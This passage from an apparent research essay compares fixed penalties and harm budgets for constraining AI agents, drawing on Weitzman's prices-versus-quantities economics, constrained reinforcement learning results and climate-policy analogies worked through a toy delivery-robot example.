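### What the operator gains and what outsiders lose

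The formula for Δ combines a gain to one party with a loss to another. Separating them gives

operator's extra return = σ²/(2c), and outsiders' extra damage = eσ²/(2c²).

As before, letting harm vary with s helps the operator but raises average damage when marginal damage is rising. The operator gains 4.5 under both damage curves, while outsiders lose 2.25 under the first and 6.75 under the second.

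Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, similarly divide a price's advantage into cost savings and benefit losses. In environmental policy, the same citizens often receive some of the savings as customers of the polluting industry and bear some of the losses as people who breathe the air. A pedestrian in the square may never have ordered a parcel, and so would bear the losses without sharing in the savings.

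If marginal damage rises at all with harm, and its level is independent of s, a budget leaves outsiders with less expected damage than a price that produces the same average harm. This holds even where the price gives higher total welfare. The averages also don't show who gets hurt, and under the price, the people knocked down on the profitable days are probably not the people spared on the others.

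Payments to outsiders could change this, depending on their form. If the operator fully compensates outsiders for the damage, they break even under both instruments, and the operator still prefers the price because it keeps the whole 2.25. Suppose the operator instead pays a flat 6 per unit of harm. Average harm is 4 under either instrument, so outsiders receive 24 on average. Their average net gain is then 4 under the budget but only 1.75 under the price. The payment is worth much more to them than the choice of instrument, but it doesn't remove the 2.25 gap.

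Weitzman's comparison takes no account of whether anyone makes these payments. Karp, for example, leaves tax payments and permit revenue out of welfare, treating them as pure transfers. A real tax does not necessarily compensate the injured either. Hsu notes that Sweden returns the revenue from its nitrogen oxide tax to the producers, in proportion to their energy output. If the penalty exists only in training, the operator would have to set up a separate fund to compensate the people harmed, and would have to find them. Money is also a poor remedy for some injuries a robot can cause.

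A designer who wants to protect outsiders who aren't compensated can set the price higher. With the first damage curve, a price of about 6.38 lowers expected damage to 20, the same as under the budget. Harm is then about 6.6 or 0.6, depending on s, and the operator earns 34.1 on average instead of 32. With the second curve, matching the budget's expected damage of 12 takes a price of about 7.34. At that price the robot does no harm when s is −3, and the operator's average return falls to 28.8, compared with 32 under the budget. Weitzman's slopes therefore matter even to a designer who puts outsiders first, if the designer's measure is expected damage, but they don't help outsiders who would rather avoid days of high damage.

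### When gain and damage rise together

So far, s and u have been independent, but an agent's abilities can affect both. Suppose a new controller lets the robot drive faster through the square, so each shortcut saves more time and each collision injures the pedestrian more badly. If the harm signal counts collisions, both marginal gain and marginal damage have risen.

In a footnote, Weitzman added a term for this. If κ is the covariance of s and u, that is, the average of their product, the advantage of a price becomes

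Δ = σ²(c − e)/(2c²) − κ/c.

Suppose marginal damage rises by 2 when s is +3 and falls by 2 when s is −3, so that κ = 6. Under the price, the robot does 7 units of harm when each unit is more damaging and 1 unit when each is less damaging. This adds (2 × 7 − 2 × 1)/2 = 6 to average damage. Under the budget, the robot does 4 units of harm either way, so the changes in marginal damage cancel on average. With the first damage curve, the price goes from 2.25 better than the budget to 3.75 worse. The operator still gains 4.5 from the price, but outsiders now lose 8.25.

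The best response to s is now smaller, because extra damage offsets most of the extra value of a shortcut. Harm should move by only two-thirds of a unit in each direction, but the price moves it by 3 units.

Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, took up the neglected footnote after two decades in which environmental economists had generally treated uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant to the choice. Karp puts the resulting test compactly. Let k be the rise in marginal damage that accompanies, on average, a rise of 1 in marginal gain, which is κ/σ². A price wins only if

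1 − 2k > e/c.

In the running example e/c is 0.5, so the price does worse than the budget once k exceeds 0.25, meaning that a rise of 3 in marginal gain comes with a rise of more than 0.75 in marginal damage. If k is above 0.5, the budget does better however flat the damage curve is. For example, with constant marginal damage and k at two-thirds, as above, the price of 6 does worse than the budget by 1.5. *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies* (Stranlund, 2015) makes the related point that, with correlation, constant marginal damage no longer guarantees that a tax is best.

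An agent that profits by taking from outsiders is an extreme case. Suppose a sales agent learns to write more persuasive misleading messages, and each additional dollar it gains per message is a dollar the recipient loses. Then u equals s and k is 1. The best amount of harm doesn't depend on s, so a budget set at that amount stays right as s changes. Under a fixed price, the agent sends more of these messages as it gets better at writing them.

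Climate policy shows how much correlation can matter. Newell and Pizer found that a carbon price would bring several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit. Carbon dioxide accumulates over decades, so one year's emissions barely change the total, and marginal damage within the year is nearly flat. Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, agree that marginal damage is nearly flat but dispute that this settles the choice in favor of a price. An invention that makes it cheaper to cut emissions today will also make it cheaper later. Future emissions then fall, and a ton emitted now does less damage because it joins a smaller stock. Marginal gain and marginal damage therefore move together, and for plausible values a cap can beat a tax. Karp now considers positive correlation the leading case for pollutants that accumulate.

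We would need evidence about AI agents to know whether it is also the leading case for them. I can't assume it for every agent, because the correlation can also be negative. For example, an upgrade might make the robot faster and give it softer bumpers.

Then u would be −2 when s is +3, the price would do better than the budget by 8.25, and outsiders would be better off under the price by 3.75. This is the exception to the rule that a budget protects outsiders better than a price with the same average harm.

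The choice of harm signal also causes part of the correlation. If the signal recorded the severity of injuries instead of the number of collisions, a faster robot would register more harm per collision, and the damage per recorded unit might not change. A designer who expects an agent's abilities to grow has good reason to measure harm in units close to what outsiders suffer. If that isn't possible, the case for a budget is stronger.

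### Many agents under one price or one budget

Companies rarely deploy just one robot. Weitzman extended his formula to n producers whose outputs add up. Suppose each robot's marginal gain falls n times as fast as before, so that the whole fleet has the same curve as the single robot did. Each robot has its own s with variance σ², and the correlation between any two robots' values is ρ. The advantage of a common price over separate equal budgets is

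Δₙ = σ²/(2c) − (eσ²/(2c²)) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The operator's gain is the same as with one robot, because each robot still adjusts to its own circumstances. Outsiders' extra damage depends on how much the fleet's total harm varies, and independent variations partly cancel because some robots often do less harm while others do more. A single robot was better under a budget with the second damage curve, 3h²/4. For the fleet, the advantage of the price with that curve is as follows.

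| Robots | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.25 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| 2 | 1.13 | −0.56 | −1.91 |
| 10 | 3.83 | 0.79 | −1.64 |
| 100 | 4.43 | 1.09 | −1.58 |

Two independent robots are enough to change whether a budget or a price is better, but a hundred closely correlated ones are not. Weitzman expected producers with similar technology to have a correlation near 1. AI agents are often copies of the same model, so a single update can raise the gain from harm for all of them at once. Differences between streets and customers lower the correlation, and which effect is larger will vary by deployment.

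The cancelling also requires that damage depend on the fleet's total harm. This is roughly true of air pollution, or of automated requests that overload a shared server. It isn't true of robots that knock people down in different squares, because fewer injuries in one square don't make up for more injuries in another. If each robot affects its own set of outsiders, with its own rising damage curve, the formula for one agent applies, however large the fleet.

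Even when harm adds up, separate budgets waste some of the operator's return. If one robot's multiplier settles at 3 and another's at 9, moving a unit of harm from the first to the second would raise the total return by about 6 without changing total harm. Weitzman credits the economist John Dales with a better arrangement, in which the government fixes the total and polluters trade shares of it. A designer can do the same by giving the fleet one budget and one multiplier. With two independent robots and the second damage curve, a shared budget beats separate budgets by 2.25, while the common price beats them by 1.13. Expected damage stays at 12. Once the budget is shared, the price no longer has an advantage in dividing harm among the robots, and the comparison again depends on the slopes.

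Trading works less well when only a few separate operators bid for shares. In Karp's model, each bidder understates its demand to push down the permit price, so some permits don't go where they are worth most. By his formulas, this loses a quarter of the gain from trade with three bidders but only about 1% with ten. Agents may also differ in how much damage each unit of their harm does. *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation* (Kang, 2026) finds that a regulator guarding against the worst possible pattern of these differences should use a ceiling. If the regulator knows whether the agents that gain most also do the most damage per unit, a uniform tax can be best instead.

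Researchers have tested both shared multipliers and taxes with several learning agents. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns that if each agent optimizes its own Lagrangian, the team may break a global limit. The paper's method applies one multiplier to the whole team. In a simulated task, teams of 3 to 10 agents had to spread out over a set of targets without colliding, and the method achieved better combinations of coverage and safety than five established methods. The collisions were between team members, though, so the experiment did not test harm to third parties.

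Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, trained a central planner program to set Pigouvian taxes. The planner observes the whole environment and every agent's action. At each step it takes a share of the agents' rewards and distributes allowances from the pool, and it learns to maximize the agents' total reward. In one test, a game called Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing if nobody clears away waste, and clearing it earns nothing. In an example with five agents, two became full-time harvesters and were taxed heavily, one became a full-time cleaner and received large allowances, and two did both jobs. In another game, Escape Room, some agents must take a penalty for pulling a lever so that others can leave and collect a reward. The taxed agents learned to cooperate quickly, while ordinary self-interested learners failed completely.

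These results show that a program can learn useful taxes without a person working out the damage by hand. They don't show that a fixed price beats a budget under uncertainty, because the planner observes everything and can change its rates at every step. Its tax is therefore much closer to the instruction depending on s that Weitzman thought impractical. The planner also counts only the rewards of the agents in the game, and the allowances go to other agents. Unless the designer added a pedestrian's losses to the planner's objective, the planner would tax a robot for blocking another robot but not for knocking the pedestrian down.

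## Why a fixed penalty can miss a limit on harm

In the running example, a designer who knows s can get the same amount of harm with either a price or a budget. This is because the robot's marginal gain falls steadily, so each small rise in the price removes a little harm. Many agents instead choose among a few distinct ways of doing a task. Even a designer who knows everything about such an agent may find no price that holds its harm at the limit.

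Suppose a robot has only two policies (the figures are again invented). The careful one returns 10 per episode and does no harm. The fast one returns 16 and does 10 units of harm. Under an expected harm budget of 4 per episode, the robot does best by driving fast in 40% of episodes, which gives an average harm of 4 and an average return of 12.4. One more unit of budget lets it drive fast in another 10% of episodes, which raises its average return by 0.6, so the shadow price is 0.6.

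If a fixed penalty of 0.59 per unit of harm replaces the budget, fast driving scores 16 − 5.9 = 10.1 and careful driving scores 10, so the robot always drives fast and harm is 10. At 0.61, fast driving scores 9.9, so the robot always drives carefully and harm is 0. At exactly 0.6, both policies and every mixture of them score 10, so the robot has no reason to choose the mixture that meets the budget. The shadow price would also be 0.6 if the budget were 1 or 9.

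Even slight uncertainty about the fast policy's return makes this worse. If the return is 15.5 or 16.5 with equal chance, a penalty of 0.6 produces harm of 0 or 10, respectively. Under the budget, harm stays at 4 in both cases, and the shadow price is 0.55 or 0.65.

### Harm that responds in jumps

An agent with finitely many situations and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in the same situation. Each policy is a point on a graph with harm on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. The agent can reach any point on the straight line between two policies by randomizing between them. The curve of best returns for each harm budget therefore follows the upper edge of the reachable region, which is made of straight segments that meet at corners. Boutilier and Lu proved in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained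 Markov Decision Processes* that the curve has this shape when the task has a fixed number of steps. If the agent cannot randomize, the curve is a staircase.

A penalty leads the agent to a corner of this edge. As the penalty rises, harm stays the same until the penalty passes the slope of the next segment, then drops to the level at the next corner. Suppose the robot also has a moderate policy with return 14 and harm 4. The edge then has a slope of 1 up to the moderate policy and 1/3 beyond it, so any penalty between 1/3 and 1 gives harm of exactly 4. The designer still can't use a penalty to get harm of 6. If the moderate policy returned only 12, it would lie below the line between careful and fast, and no penalty would select it. A budget of 4 would still select it if the designer ruled out randomizing.

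More policies usually mean shorter segments and smaller jumps, but not always. In Rawat's carbon simulation, the shadow price stays near 1.20 over most of the range, so lowering a fixed carbon price from just above 1.20 to 1.10 would raise the best policy's emissions from at most 31 tons to roughly 90.

These straight segments correspond to the flat stretches of marginal cost where Weitzman found that a price works badly. Under his formula, a price is infinitely worse than a quantity on those stretches and equally good "at the elbows" between them. He added that a price cannot control output at all on a flat stretch unless some hidden fixed factor bends the cost curve.

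The calculated loss is infinite only because the calculation divides by a slope of zero. A real agent's harm has a maximum, so its loss is finite. Suppose damage depends on average harm h over many episodes and equals 0.075h². The budget of 4 then maximises welfare, at 12.4 − 1.2 = 11.2. Under a penalty, welfare is 10 if the robot is always careful and 16 − 7.5 = 8.5 if it is always fast. A designer who can't avoid some error should therefore set the penalty slightly too high rather than slightly too low.

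### Smoothing the response with entropy

One remedy is to reward the agent for some randomness. Entropy measures how random a choice is, and is highest when every option is equally likely. If training adds τ times the entropy to the robot's score, the best chance of driving fast at a penalty p is

q = 1 / (1 + e^((10p − 6)/τ)),

and average harm is 10q. The jump becomes a slope, which is gentler when τ is larger.

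| Penalty | Harm, no entropy bonus | Harm, τ = 0.1 | Harm, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| 0.58 | 10 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.60 | anything from 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

With τ at 1, a fixed penalty of 0.64 meets the budget of 4. If the fast policy's return then turns out to be 15.5, harm is 2.9 instead of 0, and if it turns out to be 16.5, harm is 5.2 instead of 10.

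Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the general version of this fact in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. With an entropy bonus, each multiplier has exactly one best policy, so the multiplier that meets the budget also determines the policy. They compared their method with an ordinary multiplier method on a problem with two actions and one limit, much like the choice between careful and fast. The ordinary method kept oscillating, while theirs settled on the best policy within the limit.

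The bonus also rewards pointless randomness. If the robot had a third policy that did as much harm as the fast one but returned only 14, it would choose that policy about 5% of the time at a penalty of 0.64 and τ = 1. Reducing τ reduces this waste but makes the robot's response to the penalty steep again.

Training can also be slow. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the final policy of an entropy-based method approaches the constrained optimum. Under their bound, halving the permitted error can take 64 times as many updates. The newer bound by Lu and colleagues reduces this to about 11 times. Ding and colleagues also point out that training with a slightly tighter limit can keep the final policy within the real one.

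### What zero duality gap leaves open

The two-policy example is consistent with Paternain and colleagues' theorem that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap. For any penalty p per unit of harm, the agent's highest return net of the penalty, plus p times the budget, is an upper bound on the best return within the budget. For the robot with a budget of 4, this bound is 16 at p = 0, 14.2 at p = 0.3, 12.4 at p = 0.6 and 14 at p = 1. The duality gap is the difference between the bound's lowest value and the best return within the budget. Both are 12.4, so the gap is zero.

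The theorem therefore gives the designer the right price and the right return, but not a policy. The best policy within the budget is always among those that score highest at the right price, but in this example the policy of always driving fast is too.

Ding and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the assumption that maximizing reward minus the right penalty solves the constrained problem. Their example also appears in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). An agent starts on the left three-quarters of the time and on the right otherwise. On the left it can stay, which earns nothing, or move, which earns a reward of 1 but a safety score of −1. On the right it automatically gets a reward of 1 and a safety score of 1. Its average safety score must be at least 0, and only the first step counts. The agent does best by moving from the left a third of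 the time, for an average reward of 0.5. But a problem with a single combined reward always has a deterministic policy among its best solutions, and standard algorithms often return one. In this example, a deterministic policy either never moves from the left, which earns an average of only 0.25, or always moves, which breaks the safety limit.

The blog post compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each option a third of the time, every strategy does equally well on average, including always playing rock. But an opponent who can adapt will exploit someone who always plays rock, so only the even mixture is safe. Similarly, only the 40% mixture is safe for the robot when the multiplier can change in response to the robot's strategy.

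An operator may be reluctant to deploy a policy that randomizes. According to the blog post, such a policy raises problems of accountability and explanation. For example, a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car is unlikely to accept that it drove fast because of a random number. The post also shows that ruling out randomness can reduce return and make the problem harder to compute, since even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits can be intractable.

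Deterministic policies are enough when the randomness comes from the environment. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) studies problems where situations vary continuously and no exact situation has a positive probability of occurring. A robot could then use an irrelevant sensor reading to decide when to drive fast, doing so only when the reading falls in the lowest 40% of its range. The duality gap is still zero, but the right multiplier still doesn't identify the right policy, because at a penalty of 0.6 a cut-off of 90% would score as well as one of 40%.

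### Keeping the multiplier running

A fixed set of weights can be even less informative when there are several limits. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that monitors two regions, R1 and R2. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and should spend as much of the rest as possible at a base, R0. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The agent solves the problem by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability, because it then spends a third of its time in each place.

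Suppose a designer instead gives the agent 1 point for each step at the base and a fixed number of points for each step in a region. If both regions are worth less than 1 point per step, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two regions together. If one region is worth more than 1 point and more than the other region, the agent stays there forever. If both are worth exactly 1 point, every policy earns the same score. No choice of point values singles out a policy that meets both requirements.

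Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by including the multipliers in what the agent observes. In training, the agent learns the best response to many multiplier values. After deployment, the usual rule keeps updating the multipliers, so a region's multiplier rises while the agent neglects that region. The agent switches policy when the accumulated shortfall gets large enough.

Their theorem guarantees that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and that the gap between the average return and the best possible return is at most proportional to the step size. It needs the same conditions as the zero duality gap theorem, plus measurements that are right on average. In a simulation with four regions and required shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 test runs met the requirements.

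If the careful-and-fast robot starts with a multiplier of zero and updates it after each episode with a step size of 0.04, it first drives fast three times, which raises the multiplier to 0.72. It then repeats a five-episode pattern of careful, fast, careful, careful, fast, which gives fast driving 40% of the time without random choice. Total harm never exceeds the accumulated budget by more than 20 units. With a step size of 0.004, the robot would drive fast at least 25 times before its first careful episode, and the excess would reach 150 units. A small step size therefore improves the guarantee on return but can increase harm to the outsiders present at the start. With the larger step size and a starting multiplier of 0.64, the excess never goes above 4 units.

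Ordinary Lagrangian training also switches back and forth like this, but it has to relearn the policy each time. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tried it on the monitoring problem, the policy took about 8,000 more rounds of training to switch after a multiplier crossed the critical value, and the violation grew in the meantime.

Their remedy depends on measuring harm after deployment. If the robot's collision sensor fails and records zero, the multiplier falls to zero and the robot drives fast in every episode. Even with a working sensor, the harm in each episode is either 0 or 10, so the people present in the fast episodes bear all the harm.

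### The argument for constraints over penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default in deep learning whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. In their simplest example, the task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimize a loss, cos x, while limiting sin x, which can stand for harm. If harm may be at most 0.6, the best choice has harm of exactly 0.6, a loss of 0.8 and a Lagrange multiplier of 0.75.

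No fixed penalty leads to this point. The total is lowest at maximum harm for any penalty below 1, including 0.75, and lowest at zero harm for any penalty above 1. At exactly 1, the two extremes tie with a total of 1, while the desired point has a total of 1.4. This result is worse than in the careful-and-fast example, where the desired mixture at least ties for the best score.

The example applies to agents only if they can't randomize. An agent that could choose maximum harm 60% of the time and zero harm otherwise would have average harm of 0.6 and an average loss of 0.4, half the loss of the best fixed choice. Randomizing this way closes the duality gap in the theorem by Paternain and colleagues. The sine example is therefore a better model of a deterministic policy, or of a limit that must hold every time, than of an expected budget.

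Ramirez and colleagues also argue that tuning a penalty takes repeated training runs. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and required that at most half of its weights be active. They needed seven runs to find a penalty that brought the share within one percentage point of 50%. The two starting penalties left 84.5% and 25.3% of the weights active, and the seventh run reached 50.5%. They say a constrained method can reach the target in one run.

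The paper's results weaken this example, however. The second run already met the requirement, with 25.3% of weights active and a training accuracy of 99.97%. The five extra runs were needed only to get close to the limit, and they raised accuracy by just 0.02 percentage points, to 99.99%. For an agent, the equivalent would be a penalty that is too high but barely reduces the operator's return. In the careful-and-fast example, though, the operator loses 2.4 of a possible 12.4, so whether further tuning is worthwhile depends on the task.

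A second experiment supports their argument better. A simple classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalties between 0 and 100 came within a percentage point of the target, and the closest overshot to 75% and reduced accuracy to 74%. With an adaptive multiplier in place of a fixed penalty, 15 of the same 20 values worked as step sizes, and accuracy was 84%. The paper concedes that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the penalties tried, so a penalty fixed near that value would probably have worked, but a designer would know to try it only after running the adaptive method.

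Their third argument is about accountability. Raising a stated limit is a visible change that other people can contest, while lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning. In the extreme case of the two-policy robot, changing the penalty from 0.61 to 0.59 looks like a rounding adjustment but raises harm from 0 to 10. Of the three arguments, this one seems to me the most important for outsiders, who rarely see how an agent was trained but could check its record against a published limit.

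This argument supports publishing a limit more than it supports any particular training method. A designer could train with a fixed penalty, measure the harm and refuse to deploy an agent that exceeds the published limit. A designer who uses a constraint could quietly relax it by narrowing the definition of harm.

### Testing the counterarguments

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may fit better when the quantity is a preference with no clear threshold. This makes economic sense if each unit of harm always costs outsiders 0.5. The fast policy then adds 6 to the operator's return and 5 to damage, so always driving fast gives the highest total welfare, 11. A penalty of 0.5 per unit leads to that policy, while a budget of 4 units gives total welfare of 10.4. The jump in harm is then the correct response by the standard of total welfare, but outsiders who receive no compensation would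 still prefer the budget, under which they lose 2 instead of 5.

Fixed penalties are also simpler to use, though this saves little computing time, since an adaptive multiplier added about 5% to a five-second run and under 2% to an eight-minute run. A stronger argument for them is that they often work well enough, as the digit experiment shows. Ramirez and colleagues answer that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. That is true, but a penalty set too high does meet the requirement.

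They also admit that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and their sine example shows this. The plain multiplier rule failed, either oscillating or getting stuck at one of the extremes, and succeeded only after they added a strong proportional term, as in PID control. They argue that using a penalty instead only moves the difficulty into choosing its size. This is convincing for the sine example, where no penalty works at all, but the constrained method also has settings that a designer must find by trial.

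The last objection is that a limit met in training may fail on new data. They respond, correctly, that penalties have the same weakness, but that doesn't help third parties. Both of their experiments measured compliance on the training data. A multiplier that keeps updating after deployment, as in the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, can correct some of these failures, but only after the agent has done enough measured harm to raise the multiplier.

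## Damage that jumps at a threshold

In the examples so far, damage rises smoothly with harm, but some damage jumps at a threshold. A clinic's booking server, for example, handles automated requests until it runs out of capacity, and then no patient can book. For damage like this, a budget set just below the threshold seems like the obvious instrument. Newell and Pizer give the standard intuition that steep marginal damage amounts to a dangerous threshold and that a quantity limit keeps the polluter below it. Sterner, in a textbook chapter on uncertainty, adds that the right tax would be hard to estimate, and that a tax gives polluters a reason to keep cutting even below the threshold, where pollution does little damage.

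### A cliff in a known place

Suppose the delivery robot does outsiders no damage when h is at most 5, but causes a single loss of 60 when h is above 5. The operator's return is the same as before, with s at +3 or −3. A budget of 5 gives an average return of 37.5 and prevents the loss. Even a designer who knew s could do no better, because h = 5 is best for both values of s.

A price has to be high enough for the days when shortcuts are worth most. When s is +3, the robot stops at h = 13 − p, so limiting harm to 5 requires a price of 8. When s is −3, the first unit of harm is worth only 7 to the operator, so at a price of 8 the robot takes no shortcuts. Welfare is 52.5 on the first kind of day and 0 on the second, an average of 26.25.

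The whole difference of 11.25 comes out of the operator's return. Outsiders lose nothing under either instrument, so in this case the operator is the one with reason to ask for a budget. But outsiders are safe under the price only if the designer sets it for the worst case, and there are two reasons to doubt that the designer will.

A designer who maximizes total welfare may prefer a price below the safe one. If the loss is 50 instead of 60, the best price is 2. Harm is then 11 when s is +3, which causes the disaster every time, and 5 otherwise. Average welfare is 27.5, slightly more than at the safe price. The best budget is still 5, which prevents the disaster.

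A safe price also requires s to have a known maximum. Suppose s instead follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation of 3. A price of 8 then lets the robot go over the edge on 16% of days. Reducing that to one day in a thousand requires a price of about 14.3, which leaves the robot idle on 92% of days. A budget of 5 keeps the robot from going over the edge whatever the value of s. This seems to be the strongest argument for a budget, because nobody knows the upper limit of s for an agent whose skills are still improving.

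### A cliff in an unknown place

Designers often don't know where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The chance that h units of harm go past it is h/10, so expected damage is 60 × h/10 = 6h. Marginal expected damage is therefore constant, and by Weitzman's formula a price does better than a budget. The best budget is 4 and yields average welfare of 8, while a price of 6 yields 12.5. The chance of disaster is 40% under the budget. It also averages 40% under the price, but it is 70% when s is +3 and 10% when s is −3.

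The following table adds some cases in between. In each row, the edge is equally likely to be anywhere in the stated range.

| Position of the edge | Best budget | Welfare | Chance of disaster | Best price | Welfare | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 0 | 8 | 26.25 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 9 | 22 | 0 |
| 2 to 8 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 12.25 | 8% |
| 1 to 9 | 2.5 | 10.6 | 19% | 6 | 14 | 38% |
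| 0 to 10 | 4 | 8 | 40% | 6 | 12.5 | 40% |

The budget stays safe in the first three rows because the designer sets it at the lowest possible position of the edge, although this cuts welfare by half between the first row and the third. With a range of 1 to 9, setting it that low would sacrifice too much welfare, so the best budget carries some risk. The price then yields more welfare but doubles the chance of disaster, raising outsiders' expected loss from 11.25 to 22.5, so they would still prefer the budget. In the last row, their expected loss is 24 under either the budget or the price.

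A designer can always make disaster less likely by setting a very low budget. In the last row, a budget of 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster to 5%, but the operator's return falls to 4.9. A price of 12 produces the same average risk and a return of 6.25, so a budget has no advantage over a price here. A budget keeps the robot from crossing the threshold only if the designer knows roughly where the threshold is or gives up most of the robot's usefulness.

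Weisbach (2009), in *Instrument Choice Is Instrument Design*, makes the smoothing argument about climate tipping points, the levels of warming at which severe and irreversible changes begin. Slightly more carbon dioxide makes passing one only slightly more likely, so expected harm rises smoothly even if actual harm would jump. Weisbach concludes that the possibility of tipping calls for stricter policy but doesn't favor either instrument.

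These calculations cover a single day, and the results change over many days. Suppose the threshold is unknown but fixed. A robot that has done 4 units of harm without disaster can safely do 4 units again, so under the budget the risk stays at 40% however long the robot operates. Under the price of 6, harm reaches 7 on the first day that s is +3, and the chance of ever crossing the threshold rises to 70%. A limit on harm can therefore be valuable even when nobody knows where the threshold is, because it keeps the agent at levels of harm that have already turned out to be safe. If the threshold moves at random every day, the budget loses this advantage, and either instrument will probably lead to a disaster within days.

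*The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature* (Wiskich, 2019) models a climate with an unknown temperature threshold. The best policy in the model includes a prolonged period at peak temperature, possibly because staying at a temperature the world has already survived adds less risk than going higher. This pattern resembles the fixed-edge case.

Another problem with a price that follows marginal damage is that it can fall after a disaster. Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen (2021), in *On Current and Future Carbon Prices in a Risky World*, found that the risk of an economically damaging tipping point raises the best carbon price, but that the price drops as soon as the tipping happens. In the known-cliff example, marginal damage is zero once h has passed 5, so the correct charge on the next unit of harm would be zero.

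### Pizer's climate simulations

Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, tested the cliff argument in a simulated world economy. He adapted a model by the economist William Nordhaus in which production emits greenhouse gases, the gases build up and warm the planet, and warming reduces output. He used more than a thousand possible states of the world to represent uncertainty about such things as economic growth, the cost of cutting emissions and the climate's sensitivity. The regulator chose a path of carbon taxes or tradable emission limits for 2010 to 2060 and could not revise it. After 2060, emissions fell to a low level at no cost in every run, so the comparison between taxes and limits concerned only those fifty years.

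Pizer varied how steeply damage rises. If T is warming in degrees Celsius, the share of output lost is

0.013 × (T/3)^d / (1 + 0.013 × (T/3)^d).

The loss at three degrees is always about 1.3%. The exponent d determines what happens beyond that.

| Exponent d | Loss at 4 °C | Loss at 6 °C | Better instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 5% | Price |
| 6 | 7% | 45% | About equal |
| 12 | 29% | 98% | Quantity |

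With an exponent of 2, which makes damage roughly quadratic, the best tax brought $138 billion in expected net benefits and the best emission limits brought $20 billion. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer 1997), an earlier version of the analysis, had a similar result, with $337 billion for the tax and $69 billion for the limits. The tax did better than the limits until the exponent reached about 6, a value at which six degrees of warming destroys nearly half the world's output.

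With an exponent of 12, the quantity limits did better than the tax, consistent with the cliff argument. Each policy gained more than $34 trillion compared with doing nothing, because without a policy there was a 5% chance by 2100 of losing over half of output. The limits gained over $600 billion more than the tax, which Pizer describes as barely 1% of the total gain, though his rounded figures imply closer to 2%. The limits' advantage over the tax did not exceed 10% of the gain in any of his simulations.

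The first of his two reasons is that preventing a catastrophe is worth so much that any policy which prevents it gets most of the benefit. The tax has to be high enough to prevent disaster when emissions would otherwise be very high, so it cuts emissions more than necessary in all the other cases. When damage is catastrophic, the best tax starts at $35 per ton of carbon and passes $500 by 2060, compared with a rise from about $8 to $30 when damage is quadratic.

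The robot with a known cliff at 5 shows how much this result depends on the size of the disaster. Average welfare is −5.5 with no budget or price. The budget raises it by 43 and the price by 31.75, which is 26% less. If the loss is 600 instead of 60, the budget gains 583 and the price still falls short by 11.25, or 2%. The price performs exactly as before, and the percentage falls only because the budget's gain is larger. A larger potential disaster doesn't give an operator less reason to care about losing 11.25 of return, or the world less reason to care about losing $600 billion.

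His other, more fundamental reason is that a cap on emissions doesn't cap temperature. In the model, between 50% and 78% of emitted carbon stays in the atmosphere, and a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 1.5 to 4.4 degrees. A cap that keeps warming below the threshold if the climate is highly sensitive is needlessly strict if it is less sensitive. The limits therefore overcontrol for much the same reason as the tax, and lose much of their advantage.

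These simulations favored quantity limits in one respect, because the regulator knew that damage started rising steeply at three degrees. Pizer explains that he left out uncertainty about the threshold because it smooths out the sharp rise in expected damage. If the threshold has a standard deviation of three degrees, a damage curve with an exponent of 6 becomes roughly quadratic on average. He concludes that prices work better than quantity limits when the threshold is unknown.

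Weisbach cites an International Energy Agency comparison showing that a cap on a precursor of harm can add little certainty about the harm itself. A hard cap held the concentration of carbon dioxide at 462 parts per million, while a more flexible policy let it end up anywhere between 432 and 506. Median warming was 2.49 degrees under the hard cap and 2.53 under the flexible policy, and the chances of avoiding five degrees were 98.5% and 98.3%. The flexible policy cost less than a third as much, but it was still a cap, with a floor and a ceiling on the permit price, so the comparison does not show how a pure tax would have done.

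### Precursors of harm from agents

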